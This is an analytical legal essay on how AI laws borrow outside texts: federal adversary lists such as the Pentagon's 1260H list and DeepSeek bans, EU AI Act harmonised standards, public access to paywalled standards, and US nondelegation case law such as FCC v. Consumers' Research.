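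Governors acted sooner than legislatures, but their orders were often less precise. Texas, New York and Virginia had all barred DeepSeek from government devices by mid-February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Vermilion's *AI Red Scare* (2025) notes that Louisiana's order also covers software from other hostile nations but does not name them. Louisiana agencies have to guess which countries are covered, which is worse than following either a fixed list or one that changes.

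Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, in effect since January, prohibits contractors from using AI developed by companies on the 1260H list when performing Pentagon contracts, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver.

For civilian agencies, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered the removal of all DeepSeek products, including third-party services built on them. Farrell (2026) reports in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that DHS relied on a 2018 supply-chain law. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that under this law an interagency council recommends an order, and then DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The company gets notice and a chance to respond before the order, and can seek review in a federal appeals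 court afterwards. This is the fairest of the federal procedures, and a state that wants to ban a particular company's AI could reasonably refer to these orders. It should refer only to published ones, though. The DeepSeek order dated from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, but did not become public until 19 October.

A proposed No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban across the executive branch. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced it in June 2025 with members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Jamison, 2025, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Ban Government Use of Foreign Adversary AI Tools*). According to TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*, the bill would cover China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, the four covered nations. The council behind the DeepSeek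 order would keep a public list of the banned AI, and a developer could ask to have its product removed by showing that no adversary controls it.

### What happened when the Pentagon changed its list

On Friday 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new 1260H list for public inspection, the step before formal publication. It added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon withdrew it minutes later without explanation, and the companies' shares swung, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). The Pentagon posted and withdrew the notice again the next evening, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026).

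The day before the first posting, President Trump said he would visit Xi Jinping in April. Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions risk, noted the timing and that the withdrawn version dropped two of China's leading memory chip makers. The Pentagon never gave a reason for the withdrawal, and the timing doesn't prove that diplomacy explains it.

On 8 June it published a substantially similar list, this time with the chip makers still on it. It added 65 entities and removed ten, which brought the total to 188, according to Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*. Nobody in Congress voted that day, but the reach of at least six federal provisions changed:

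- The section 1532 ban on AI now extended to Alibaba and Baidu. Kobes and colleagues advised contractors using either company's AI to audit their systems immediately.
- A ban on Pentagon purchases from listed companies, which took effect on 30 June, covered the new names from its first day. In June 2027 it will expand to other suppliers' products that include listed companies' goods.
- The Pentagon could no longer contract with firms whose lobbyists also worked for the newly listed companies.
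- A ban on buying 3D printers from listed companies, due to start in December 2026, grew before it began.
- So did a gradual phase-out of their computers and printers, which reaches zero in 2029.
- The BIOSECURE Act, which will restrict federal money for certain biotechnology suppliers, gained WuXi AppTec, a contractor to many American drug companies.

The COINS Act, a recent investment law, could also lead the Treasury to add 1260H companies to its own list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Americans are barred from buying shares in companies on the Treasury's list.

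Congress chose this arrangement for the Pentagon and can change it, but a state that borrows the Commerce Department's list has no control over what is on it. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the list is at section 7.4 and does not mention Macau. In July 2024 Commerce renumbered the section as 791.4, and that December it added Macau to the entry for China. A law that refers to the list as amended began to cover Macau without a vote by the legislature, while a law that cited section 7.4 by number then referred to a section that no longer contained the list.

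American forces captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but his name was still on the Commerce list on 7 August. Georgia's act covers countries whose governments Commerce has designated. Because Commerce designated Maduro and his regime, it has never been clear whether Georgia's restrictions cover Venezuela. If Commerce deletes the entry, they clearly won't. Kansas's ban on AI controlled by Venezuela, however, will remain until the legislature repeals it, regardless of who governs the country.

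### Listed companies in court

In 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case, which was over an earlier version of the Pentagon's list. The evidence against Xiaomi included an award that the Chinese government had given its founder. A federal judge in Washington found the evidence too weak and blocked the designation in March, and the Pentagon removed the company in May.

Congress then wrote the broader section 1260H test, and the Pentagon began to win lawsuits over its listings. In July 2025 a judge upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and that September he upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington partly reversed the DJI decision, ruling that he had "erred by relying only on the unclassified record" (quoted in Chu 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing*, a report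 in a Chinese state newspaper). DJI stays on the list while he examines the classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

WuXi AppTec sued three days after its June listing. On 7 August Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the designation because the Pentagon had mistaken the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). For example, a $1 billion fund that holds $50 million of stock in a $40 billion company has 5% of its portfolio in that company but owns only about 0.1% of it. The Pentagon removed WuXi in November and kept the option of listing it again. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) reports that the judge had said the Pentagon could relist the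 company if it accurately explained its evidence.

Alibaba, which sued in June, has won less. In October a judge ruled that the Pentagon could not refuse contracts to companies merely because they shared lobbyists with Alibaba, which had reportedly dropped dozens of lobbyists after its listing. The order left Alibaba on the list while its main challenge continues, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling weakened one of the laws that use the list but did not affect the AI ban. Two BYD subsidiaries have also sued over the lobbying rule. Novogene, a gene-sequencing company listed in June, sued on 3 November, arguing that the Pentagon gave it no notice or chance to respond, according to *中国生物科技企业起诉美国防部，要求撤销中国军事企业认定* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

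In these cases the judges have mostly checked whether the Pentagon got its facts right and explained itself, but have been reluctant to second-guess its view of what counts as a threat. WuXi's name stayed on the published list for three months after the August injunction, although the designation had no force against the company. A clause that refers to companies "on the list" should therefore exclude any company while a court order blocks its designation.

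### Why borrow a list, and why not

States have no foreign intelligence services, so a state procurement officer can't find out who controls a Chinese software company through four layers of shareholders. The Pentagon can at least try. Using a federal list also spares vendors fifty separate investigations. Corrections to the list carry over to the state laws that refer to it, as do mistakes. A law that refers to the Pentagon's 1260H list stopped covering WuXi when the Pentagon removed the company, whereas a law that had copied the names from the June list would still cover it.

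Federal officials made each list for a particular purpose. Commerce uses its adversary list to decide which transactions to examine, and many of those may turn out to be harmless. A state that bans everything from the same countries skips that examination. The state also gives a listed company no hearing, so the company has to sue in federal court over its listing to escape a state ban that the federal officials never considered.

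Governments also use these lists as leverage in negotiations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, and in November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In June 2026 officials were still holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms they regarded as security risks, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog's repost of a news report. A state that relied on the Entity List to identify risky AI companies would have missed DeepSeek, the one that most states were worried about. This seems to me the strongest objection to borrowing federal lists, because officials can have good reasons for leaving a company off that are unrelated to the safety of its software.

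A California executive order tells the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state issues guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*. A state that normally follows a federal list could use the same kind of review to decide when to depart from it.

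### When a state acts on foreign affairs

A state that departs from federal policy towards another country faces a constitutional problem that it wouldn't face in departing from a NIST guide. In 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, now Myanmar. Three months later Congress passed milder sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift as Burma's conduct changed. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law because it penalized companies that Congress had chosen not to penalize and weakened the president's ability to offer Burma relief in exchange for reform. Massachusetts argued that it shared Congress's goals and was only choosing how to spend its own money, but the Court found neither argument sufficient.

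The Court relied on the conflict with a federal statute, so *Crosby* doesn't forbid every state purchasing rule that mentions a foreign country. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Court went further and struck down an Oregon inheritance law for intruding on foreign relations even though no federal law conflicted with it, but courts have rarely applied that decision since. States have had some success more recently. In November 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block a Florida law that limits land purchases by people domiciled in China.

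A ban on DeepSeek on government laptops is easier to defend than the Massachusetts law, since a state has an obvious interest in who can read its files. Georgia's restriction on goods is closer to a sanction because it applies to goods that can't leak information. If a state law refers to a federal list as it changes, a country drops out of the state law when the federal government removes it from the list. A fixed list like Kansas's can end up conflicting with the policy of a president who has made peace with a listed country. But a state that adopts only the names on a federal list omits the waivers and exceptions that federal law attaches to them. Massachusetts lost partly because its law left no room for the president's discretion. A state can reduce the legal risk by limiting the ban to its own systems and adopting the federal exceptions along with the list.

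## Referring to standards written by private bodies

The technical standards behind the EU's AI Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN, that sell the finished texts. By contrast, the officials who keep the US federal adversary lists answer to the president or Congress. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft act, although it mentioned neither.

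EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write short "essential requirements" for a type of product, and the standards bodies supply the detail. Toy safety law, for example, has one standard for trampolines and another for children's chemistry sets. Ho-Dac (2023) explains in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that earlier laws of this kind protected health and safety, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

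### How a European standard gets its legal effect

The Act classes software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. A company that sells such software must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, make sure people can oversee the system, and achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. The Act contains no number or test for any of these requirements.

The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request listing the requirements to cover. It sent one for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and a revised one in 2025. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, the national members collect public comments and vote, and the Commission checks the result against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard, with its number and title but not its text, in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. After that, under Article 40, the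 authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

The Journal cites a dated edition, so the reference is fixed, and the Commission is responsible for renewing it. If CEN revises a standard, the new edition carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked it and published a new reference.

A company may show that it meets the Act without following the standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that this freedom is worth much, because the essential requirements are often too vague to apply directly and following a standard is cheaper and safer. Standards can also determine who checks a system. A company that sells remote biometric identification may assess its own system if it applies harmonised standards, but otherwise needs an outside assessor.

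As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't match the request or that neglect fundamental rights. It can do so only if no reference to a suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that departs from one has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

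### The standards came late

In 2021 the Commission expected the first AI standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025. Its 2023 request for the standards set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported in 2024 that the committees were struggling to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials and researchers reviewed every draft. A year later the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the reviewers had found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. One let them publish a standard after a successful vote at the public-comment stage, without the usual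 second vote. Another gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already on the committee. In November the Commission was still pressing for "long-overdue standards", according to a trade union account in CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The first reference appeared in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. It was to EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standards on subjects such as risk management, data and human oversight had not reached that stage.

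Even this standard fits the Act awkwardly. Article 40, as enacted in 2024, applies the presumption for high-risk systems to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can create a presumption for Article 17 too, because it considered using an existing ISO standard to do so. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by listing every duty that the standards will cover.

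The Commission did not use its fallback, common specifications. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for them and might fill the gaps with guidance. It said it valued the consensus behind the committee's work and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. But common specifications also take time to write, so they help as a fallback only if work on them starts before the main plan fails. Guidance was also late. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk coincided with the July 2026 law that postponed the duties.

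### Tying the start of a duty to an unwritten text

The 2024 Act did not make the high-risk duties legally dependent on the standards. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026 whether or not anyone had written a standard, but companies had planned on having one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing this dependence into law, so that the duties would have started a set time after it confirmed that adequate support was available.

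| | Uses listed in Annex III | AI in regulated products (Annex I) | If the standards are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | The duties start anyway |
| November 2025 proposal | Six months after the Commission's confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after it, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | The duties wait, up to the latest date |
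| 2026 law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The duties start anyway |

Legislators dropped the trigger but kept the latest dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards, a lack of common specifications and guidance, and slow appointment of national authorities.

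The trigger was sensible in that no company would have faced a duty before it had instructions. But companies could not have planned for the date, and the pace of a private committee would have affected when a public law took effect. Many of the committee's experts work for companies that the law regulates. Nobody has shown that any of them stalled, but each month of delay in the committee could have postponed their employers' duties by a month.

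Fixed dates restore certainty, but they also bring back the original risk that the rules will apply before the standards are ready. The Annex III date comes a little over thirteen months after the first reference. In that time the standards bodies must finish the other texts, the Commission must check them and companies must apply them. The preamble says that the Commission should have support ready "in due time", but there is no consequence if it doesn't.

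Each month the duties are postponed also adds to the number of products exempt from them. A system is exempt if the company lawfully put the first unit of that type and model on the market before the start date, and later units are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. A ranking tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore keep screening applicants for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

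A law that relies on a standard not yet written needs a modest rule that applies until the standard is ready, as SB 1047 had for its compute threshold. A law on hiring software could require sellers to compare selection rates for men and women every year and keep the results. This rule would be cruder than a good standard, but companies could follow it as soon as the law took effect.

### Value choices and the people who make them

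Suppose the ranking software puts forward 50% of the men who apply and 42% of the women, so the women's rate is 84% of the men's. The software would meet a standard that set the minimum ratio at 80%, but not one that set it at 90%. An engineer can measure the ratio but has no special authority to say which minimum is fair.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that even ordinary safety standards contain choices like this, about how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain. They conclude that the real rule-making under the AI Act is likely to happen in the standards bodies. Consumer groups have little money to take part, and most people affected by AI systems have no experience of standardisation. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard but cannot veto it, because the Commission decides whether to withdraw the reference. In *For a standardisation governance act*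 (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC says it wants standards bodies to have no role in defining ethical values and fundamental rights.

Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* that the Act assumes every requirement can be suitably measured and that adjusting a system to pass a test will do no harm elsewhere. They surveyed 74 research papers that measured an extra property such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the score, but 59 papers gave no advice on how to use such scores during development. A company that tunes its software until it passes one fairness test may make it worse in ways the test doesn't cover. The Commission's checklist adds to this risk because it calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Vague standards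 would avoid the problem but would give companies little more guidance than the Act itself.

Ho-Dac, who volunteers on France's AI standards committee, defends rights-based standards against their critics. She argues that many of the risks the Act targets are risks to fundamental rights, so a standard that ignored rights would miss much of its purpose. She adds that standards reach engineers and companies that know little about rights law. She accepts that standards are not debated democratically and that criticisms of the process need an answer.

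People disagree about who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told the European Commission (2025) that it had identified 143 participants, more than half from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% from civil society. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group began in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

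Both figures could be right if many of the independents are people whom the campaigners counted as consultants. Neither figure is certain to cover everyone. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a plenary meeting in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). That is twice as many as the campaigners identified, and a survey covers only those who answer it. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations without consent when they pass on what they heard.

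The Commission defends the system by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who build AI systems, and that those people's employers will have to use the result. Its own advisory groups have conflict-of-interest rules, and applying them here would exclude every company that sells AI. The system is also more open than its critics sometimes suggest. Anyone can comment on a finished draft, and more than 1,000 other specialists sit on national committees. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The EU pays it and three other groups, which represent consumers, trade unions and environmentalists, a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, not just those for AI.

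The argument about conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the campaigners' more modest requests, which were to publish each expert's affiliation, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes, because none of these would exclude anyone. On publication, the Commission replied that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. That is a reason to protect drafts the bodies intend to sell, but a weak reason to hide who wrote them.

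The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the campaigners' complaint on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (summary in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026) and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

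### How far EU law lets private bodies go

The Court of Justice first dealt with this kind of problem in *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the cost of scrap metal and charged steelmakers for it. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court annulled the decision against the company. It held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can strictly review, and not a discretion so wide that the other body is in effect making policy. In 2014 the Court upheld an EU financial agency's power to ban risky trades, partly because the legislation set precise conditions for doing so, but that agency, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, was public.

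Harmonised standards formally fit within *Meroni*, because companies may ignore them and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this position is weakening. If standards in practice determine what the law requires, a court may find that the system unlawfully transfers the Commission's power. No EU court has yet struck down a harmonised standard on that ground.

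*James Elliott* (2016) strengthened both the critics' case and the Commission's. An Irish contractor had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and walls cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The contractor sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court about the European standard for such rock. The EU Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law. It also stressed that the Commission starts the process, monitors it in detail and checks the result. If so, the standards bodies are not acting alone, which helps the Commission under *Meroni*, but the Commission then has to actually supervise them.

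The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract, and that the presumption of conformity did not determine whether the rock was good enough to sell. A company that follows an AI standard could likewise satisfy regulators and still lose a contract case.

How strictly the Commission supervises the AI standards depends on what counts as technical. It has seven officials registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21, and it can refuse to publish a reference to a standard. But it told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with technical content once a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the Act. Where the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, many levels would match it, and the committee chooses among them. *Meroni* would matter most to this choice if somebody brought a case.

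The standards in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) were mandatory. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and requires laboratories to measure them by methods in named ISO standards. Dutch anti-smoking campaigners objected that laboratory machines leave open the tiny holes in a filter, while smokers cover them with their lips and fingers and so draw in far more smoke. They also objected to the tobacco industry's involvement in the ISO standards. The Court upheld the reference. It found that the international tobacco treaty does not bar the industry from all involvement in making the rules, so its role in ISO's work did not by itself invalidate the reference.

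The more useful half of the ruling for drafters is that private standards can bind the regulated industry without binding the people the law protects. The EU had not printed the ISO methods in its Official Journal, but the Court held that they could still bind companies that had access to the official text through the national standards bodies. They could not bind the public at large, so the campaigners could argue before the Dutch court that the limits should rest on a different method.

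### Whether a text for sale can bind people

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the usual price of a standard at a few hundred euros. A company that had to buy ten standards at €200 each would pay €2,000, which is little beside the cost of complying with them. The price matters more to journalists, small unions and job applicants who want to know what the company had to do. An applicant who suspects that hiring software treated them unfairly may not think a standard is worth the money.

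Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for copies of four harmonised standards, including the one for chemistry sets. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission on 5 March 2024. It held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect them. So people can now ask the Commission for a standard, but the ruling doesn't clearly entitle them to republish it.

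The Commission's view is that a standard joins EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the right of access begins only then, and the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Under that view, anyone could request EN 18286:2026 from October 2026, but nobody could have used the ruling to see it during the years when the committee was choosing its content. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman took a more open position, noting in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

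ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have more to lose than CEN, because CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards. A right of access to the European version then also gives access to a text that ISO sells worldwide. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court at the end of 2024 over the release of such texts.

American courts have approached the same question through copyright. In *Veeck* (2002), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that once towns had enacted a private building code, copyright no longer protected it as law. The appeals court in Washington ruled more narrowly in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), where three standards organisations had sued the same non-profit group for posting standards that federal regulations incorporate. It held that the posting was fair use, an exception to copyright, without deciding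 whether the standards had lost their copyright. The group made no money from the copies, it was telling people what the law was, and the organisations had not proved that they lost sales.

The publishers' sales survived partly because the laws referred to fixed editions. The publishers had already replaced the editions that Public.Resource.Org posted, and engineers tend to buy the newest one. If a reference moved to each new edition, the free copy would be the edition on sale, and the publisher would have a stronger claim of lost sales. Moving references increase the public's need for free access but make that access harder to defend under this ruling.

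The dispute has since moved to companies that publish standards for profit. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, a commercial website for builders, to take down ASTM standards that building codes incorporate, and ASTM appealed. In Congress, the Pro Codes Act would let publishers keep their copyright in standards that become law if they offer free reading online. People could read the law on the publisher's website, on the publisher's terms, but would have no guaranteed right to search, copy or annotate it elsewhere. The bill won a majority in the House in July 2024 but not the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

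### ISO 42001 as a test case

Colorado's 2024 act named ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that ISO and the IEC published in December 2023 and that costs around 200 Swiss francs. China's standards body is a full member of the joint committee that wrote it, so a state that bars Chinese AI from its own computers may still rely on a text that Chinese delegates helped write. This is normal for an international standard and doesn't indicate a flaw, but legislators who refer to one should know who votes on the next edition. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so this one is due for review by about 2028.

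The Commission decided that ISO 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's quality management duty. It found basic differences in the purpose of the two systems and in what they mean by "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could manage risks to its reputation and budget well and still do little for a rejected applicant, although ISO 42001 also asks organisations to assess effects on individuals.

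This finding also matters outside Europe. Washington's HB 2157 would presume compliance for those who follow ISO 42001, without any such check. The legislature itself would have to compare the standard with the statute, and do so again for the next edition.

The public also has weaker access to standards in the states than in Europe. ISO 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so the 2024 ruling gives nobody a right to see it. The 2023 American ruling would help somebody who posted a copy only if a court treated ISO 42001 like the standards in that case, most of which set out what people had to do. Colorado's act mostly offered ISO 42001 as one of several ways to comply, and its defence referred to the latest version, which ISO would be selling. Both points would have made the argument for free copying weaker than it was for a building code.

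A legislature that wants to name ISO 42001 can ask ISO to let the public read it for free before the vote, while it can still offer to name the standard in return. Otherwise, it can list the standard as one option alongside a free text, as Colorado did for its risk programme, so that nobody has to buy a document to learn how to obey the law.

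## What the US Constitution allows

A company that the government fines under an AI law can attack the law itself. If the law contains a moving reference, the company can argue that somebody other than Congress wrote the rule it broke. Federal judges nearly always reject that argument when the author is a federal agency, but they take it more seriously when the author is private. The federal case law comes down to four questions about a reference clause:

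1. If a federal agency writes the text, did Congress give it a principle to follow?
2. If a private body writes it, does an agency have the last word?
3. If another government writes it, did that government make the rule for its own people?
4. Can a company work out what it has to do?

The US Constitution's limits on delegating power to an agency apply to Congress, while state constitutions govern delegation by state legislatures. The requirement of fair notice applies to both, because the US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law.

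### What Congress has to tell an agency

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but Congress has always left details to others. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), an importer of barium dioxide objected that President Coolidge had raised the duty on it from four to six cents a pound. Congress had instructed the president to adjust tariffs by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the tariff because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" and the president was only applying it.

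Courts have applied that test generously ever since. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enough guidance by telling it to set air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". The Court added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Congress doesn't have to give any direction on how to define a minor technical term, but it must give substantial guidance on a task that could affect the national economy. The Court has struck down statutes under this test in only two cases, both in 1935.

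The Supreme Court came close to ending its tolerance of broad delegation in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide whether new registration duties applied to about half a million sex offenders convicted before the act passed. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three. Justice Gorsuch dissented and would have required Congress to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined his dissent. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but offered to reconsider the test in a later case, and Justice Kavanaugh did not take part. There were therefore five possible votes for a stricter rule.

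### FCC v. Consumers' Research

The universal service fund pays for phone and internet service that companies might not otherwise provide, such as in remote areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Its annual size was more than $8 billion in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund authority* (2025). Congress set it up in 1996 without fixing a budget. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications carriers a percentage of their interstate and international revenue and resets that percentage every quarter. A private non-profit company calculates the figures, which take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. If the company projects $2 billion of spending for a quarter and carriers expect $6 billion of revenue, the charge is about a third, and a carrier with $30 million of that revenue pays about $10 million.

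Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its taxing power to the FCC, which had then passed it to the company. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, agreed in 2024 and called the scheme a "double-layered delegation" (Perry, Tripp and colleagues, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge*, 2025). The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

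The challengers wanted a special rule requiring Congress to set a rate or a cap for taxes. The majority refused, partly because Congress could satisfy such a rule with a cap so high that it limited nothing. The FCC may raise only what is "sufficient" for the programme, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Congress had also specified who should benefit and what the FCC must weigh when it chooses services to fund, such as whether most households already subscribe to them. The majority called these limits "determinate standards", as quoted in HWG's *Supreme Court Rules that Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test* (2025). The statute defines universal service as an "evolving level" of services that the FCC should revise as technology advances. The Court thus upheld a statute whose scope Congress expected to change, which is useful to anyone drafting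 an AI law.

The majority upheld the private company's role because the company is subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget, may revise its projections and sets the final charge. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamps the company's figures. The majority held that the FCC's control was sufficient because the figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). It also rejected the idea that two lawful delegations can be unlawful in combination.

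Justice Gorsuch dissented, with Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that the framers had kept taxation especially close to the people's elected representatives, and that Congress had almost always set a rate or a limit when it let others collect a tax. He thought the word "sufficient" does little to restrain an agency that also decides what to pay for. He has a point about the word, but the statute's other conditions narrow the agency's choice. Most AI laws impose duties rather than taxes, so much of the dissent's historical argument would not help a company challenging one.

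The votes probably matter more to a drafter than the arguments about tax. Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, and Kavanaugh were both in the majority this time. Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Court already restrains agencies by reading their powers carefully. In 2026 the Court also declined to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to a 2020 law on hydrofluorocarbons. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes the challenge as a chance to modify or replace the test. A stricter rule is still possible, but at present only three justices have voted for one.

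### Private authors

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that made coal producers follow the wages and hours that the largest producers had negotiated with mine workers. The Court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process. It called the law "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the large producers were writing rules for their smaller competitors, whereas a public official is presumed to be neutral.

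Congress rewrote the act, and the Supreme Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The new version was constitutional because the proposed prices had no force until a public body adopted them, and the Court relied on the same reasoning in *Consumers' Research* (2025).

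An older case is more favourable to private standards. In 1893 Congress let the American Railway Association, a trade body, choose the standard height of the drawbars that couple freight cars, and the Court upheld this in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908). But the association had only one measurement to choose, and a federal commission would have chosen it if the association had not. A standards body that may rewrite a whole management system every few years has much more freedom.

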